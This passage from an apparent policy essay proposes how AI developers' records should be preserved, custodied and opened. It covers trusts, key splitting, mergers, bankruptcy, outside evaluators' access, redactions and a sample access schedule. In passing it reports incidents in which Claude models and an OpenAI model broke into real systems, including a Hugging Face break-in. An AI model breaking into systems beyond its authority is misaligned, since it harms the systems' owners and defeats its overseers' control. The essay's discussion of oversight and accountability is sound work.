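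The trust's own staff would then be a risk. The trust could encrypt the most sensitive files and split the key into five shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any three shares rebuild the key, and two reveal nothing about it. If the developer, the regulator, the trust, a university and a judge each held one share, neither the trust nor the developer could read the files alone, and the developer could not stop the other four from reading them.

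### When a developer is sold or closed

In an ordinary merger, the new owner gets the old company's records along with everything else. Passing on records can go well, as when Hewlett-Packard spun off its measurement business as Agilent in 1999 and Agilent continued to keep notebooks permanently. But it can also go badly, as when one successor of NTL inherited a lawsuit and the other got the documents.

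xAI, which developed the Grok models, is the current case. International Business Times UK reports that it has been part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, since February 2026. At least one set of its records had legal protection at the time. In January, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, the European Commission ordered X, the social network that xAI owned, to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. Unless the Commission extends the order, it will expire this month. xAI had also signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, so it had committed to keeping descriptions of its safety evaluations for at least ten years.

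Outsiders do not know who at SpaceX now controls xAI's training logs and launch messages, whether the merger changed how long staff messages are kept, or what happened to the files of people who left. SpaceX may still have all of these records, but someone who wanted to know why xAI released a particular version of Grok would not know whom to ask. New York's ownership statements, which begin in January 2027, may at least identify the company responsible.

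A bankruptcy would be more dangerous for the record because the trustee who runs it has to raise money for creditors. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a non-profit led by its co-founder bought the business, including the genetic data of millions of customers, for $305 million. Someone would probably buy an AI company's model weights too, but records of old arguments about whether to launch a model have no market value. US bankruptcy law lets a trustee abandon property worth little to the creditors.

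Kodak, one of the companies in AIP's study, gave business records to the University of Rochester a few years before it filed for bankruptcy in 2012, but not the research records of individual scientists. Germany has a better arrangement for failed companies' records. Six regional archives, run by chambers of commerce, collect business records, and the two that Anderson and Butler visited held mostly records from defunct companies. But they had few research files and were not trying to document modern high-technology firms.

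A law could require a developer to name a new custodian before any sale or closure, and forbid it to delete anything until the custodian confirmed that it had received the files and could open them. The developer could also pay for storage in advance, much as owners of US nuclear plants must set aside money to dismantle the plants. Ten years of storage for Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would cost about $230,000, at the $23,000 a year estimated earlier.

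### What outside evaluators can see now

Most outsiders who read a developer's internal records today do so under a contract with the company. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. As of 23 November, METR listed no report on the incidents among its publications.

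These terms are much better than those for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had planned two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice. OpenAI had preserved the model mainly responsible for the break-in, which was the most important piece of evidence, but the investigators could not run it because OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using it.

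The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Developers also control what evaluators may publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

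In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto but can still demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

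The first results came on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers will find little of the evidence they would need to judge who was right about the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described in October.

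METR at least disclosed the redactions, so a later investigator will know to ask for the missing text. Someone other than Anthropic should hold the full version, with a set date for making it available. An outside custodian should also hold the evaluators' notes, since Anthropic may end up holding whatever they wrote on its laptops.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit, with deeper access at each. The first matches the best work AI evaluators were doing in January 2026. At the second, auditors see more internal information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess the whole company as well as its models. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but the fourth would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

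Under this proposal, auditors could see training processes, the use of computing power and records of how the company makes decisions. A few of them might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's findings to lapse once the system has changed too much for them to apply. An archive should still keep them, because they show what the auditors and the company believed at the time.

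### Reasons to close or destroy a record

Users' privacy is the best reason to delete anything from the record. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for the purpose it collected them for. The regulation makes an exception for archiving in the public interest and for historical research, if the archive takes precautions such as replacing names with codes. Users can't insist on deletion if it would seriously impair the archive's purpose.

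A developer probably can't use the archiving exception simply by calling its own servers an archive. The regulation's preamble describes public-interest archives as bodies with a legal duty to acquire and preserve records. A national archive would usually qualify, and a trust could if a law gave it that duty. Even then, an accountability archive needs very few user chats. It could keep the chats connected with an incident, remove the names, and let the company delete the rest on schedule.

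Staff messages can also contain private material. In 2003 the US energy regulator published hundreds of thousands of emails from its investigation of Enron, including personal messages unrelated to the case. An archivist should check staff messages for such material before releasing them, and the trust would have to budget time and money for this.

Trade secrets justify a delay. A rival that learned Anthropic's training methods this year could copy them, but the same methods will probably be obsolete long before 2046. Anderson and Butler note that industrial secrets lose their value quickly. But they found that companies often kept papers closed long after that, because nobody had set up a way for outsiders to see them. A fixed opening date would prevent the record from staying closed after its secrets have lost their value.

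A developer can reduce the risk that someone steals a dangerous model's weights by keeping one encrypted copy offline and a second at another site, and deleting any others. If it can't protect even those two, it should destroy them and keep the transcripts, the test results and the hash. It should also record who decided to destroy the weights and why.

Details from tests of whether an AI model can help with biological or cyber weapons can stay dangerous for decades. The executive order on classified information opens most US secrets after 25 years but lets key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction stay closed longer. An AI archive could similarly open the score, the date and the names of those who saw the result earlier than the prompts and answers that might help an attacker, since investigators can usually establish who ignored a warning without seeing that material.

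Fear of lawsuits is the weakest reason, because the companies that fear them most are those that have done something wrong. This fear doesn't always stop them from publishing. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. Alabama had served its subpoena earlier the same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

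Courts could still obtain records that a developer deposits with a trust. If the developer has the right to get its documents back, a US judge can generally order it to produce them, and the trust could also receive a subpoena. Developers could fairly object that strangers might search the deposit for something to sue over. Closing it to the public for some years would meet most of that objection and leave courts and regulators with their existing powers.

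### A sample schedule

The schedule below is only an illustration. The periods run from the date of the record, and a court could order access at any time. "Approved researchers" are people whom the trust has vetted and who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

| Record | Who reads it at once | After five years | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records and related staff messages | Board, regulator and outside evaluators; the public gets a summary | Approved researchers, without the names of junior staff | Everyone, with names |
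| Safety test results and transcripts | Regulator and outside evaluators; the public gets the scores | Everyone, except for hazardous details and personal data | Everyone, except for details that a new review finds still hazardous |
| Training settings and reward rules | Regulator and outside evaluators, on the developer's premises | Approved researchers, on the trust's premises | Everyone |
| Checkpoints | Outside evaluators, who run them on isolated machines | Approved researchers, who send in tests for the developer to run | Anyone may send in tests; the weights stay closed unless a review finds them safe |
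| User conversations linked to an incident | Incident responders and outside evaluators, without names | Approved researchers; the trust deletes what nobody needs | Approved researchers, who see a small anonymous sample |

The Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after five years, and California makes developers keep redacted information for the same period. After five years, most models will be out of date and many of the people involved will have changed jobs. But the Federal Reserve's committee members spoke more cautiously even with that delay, so the schedule keeps junior employees' names confidential for longer, though not the names of senior people who had the power to decide.

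A US patent normally lasts 20 years, and British government departments must usually hand over their historical records within the same period. The American Institute of Physics requires permission from an officer of the depositing organisation to see anything less than 25 years old, according to its catalogue entry for the *Records of H. William Koch*, a former director. A developer should not have that power over records of its own conduct. Keeping records closed for 30 years, as the Penney report was, would be too long, because people under suspicion might retire or die before anyone could clear them.

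Under this schedule, a regulator could have read the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update within days of its release in April 2025. Approved researchers could read them in April 2030, and everyone else in April 2045. A tester who was 30 at the release would be 50 by then and might still work in the industry.

A developer that wanted to keep a record closed for longer would have to persuade the trust. If the trust agreed, it would publish the reason and a new opening date no more than five years away, and the developer would have to apply again for another delay. Anyone could ask the trust to open a record early, for instance because a similar model had just injured someone.
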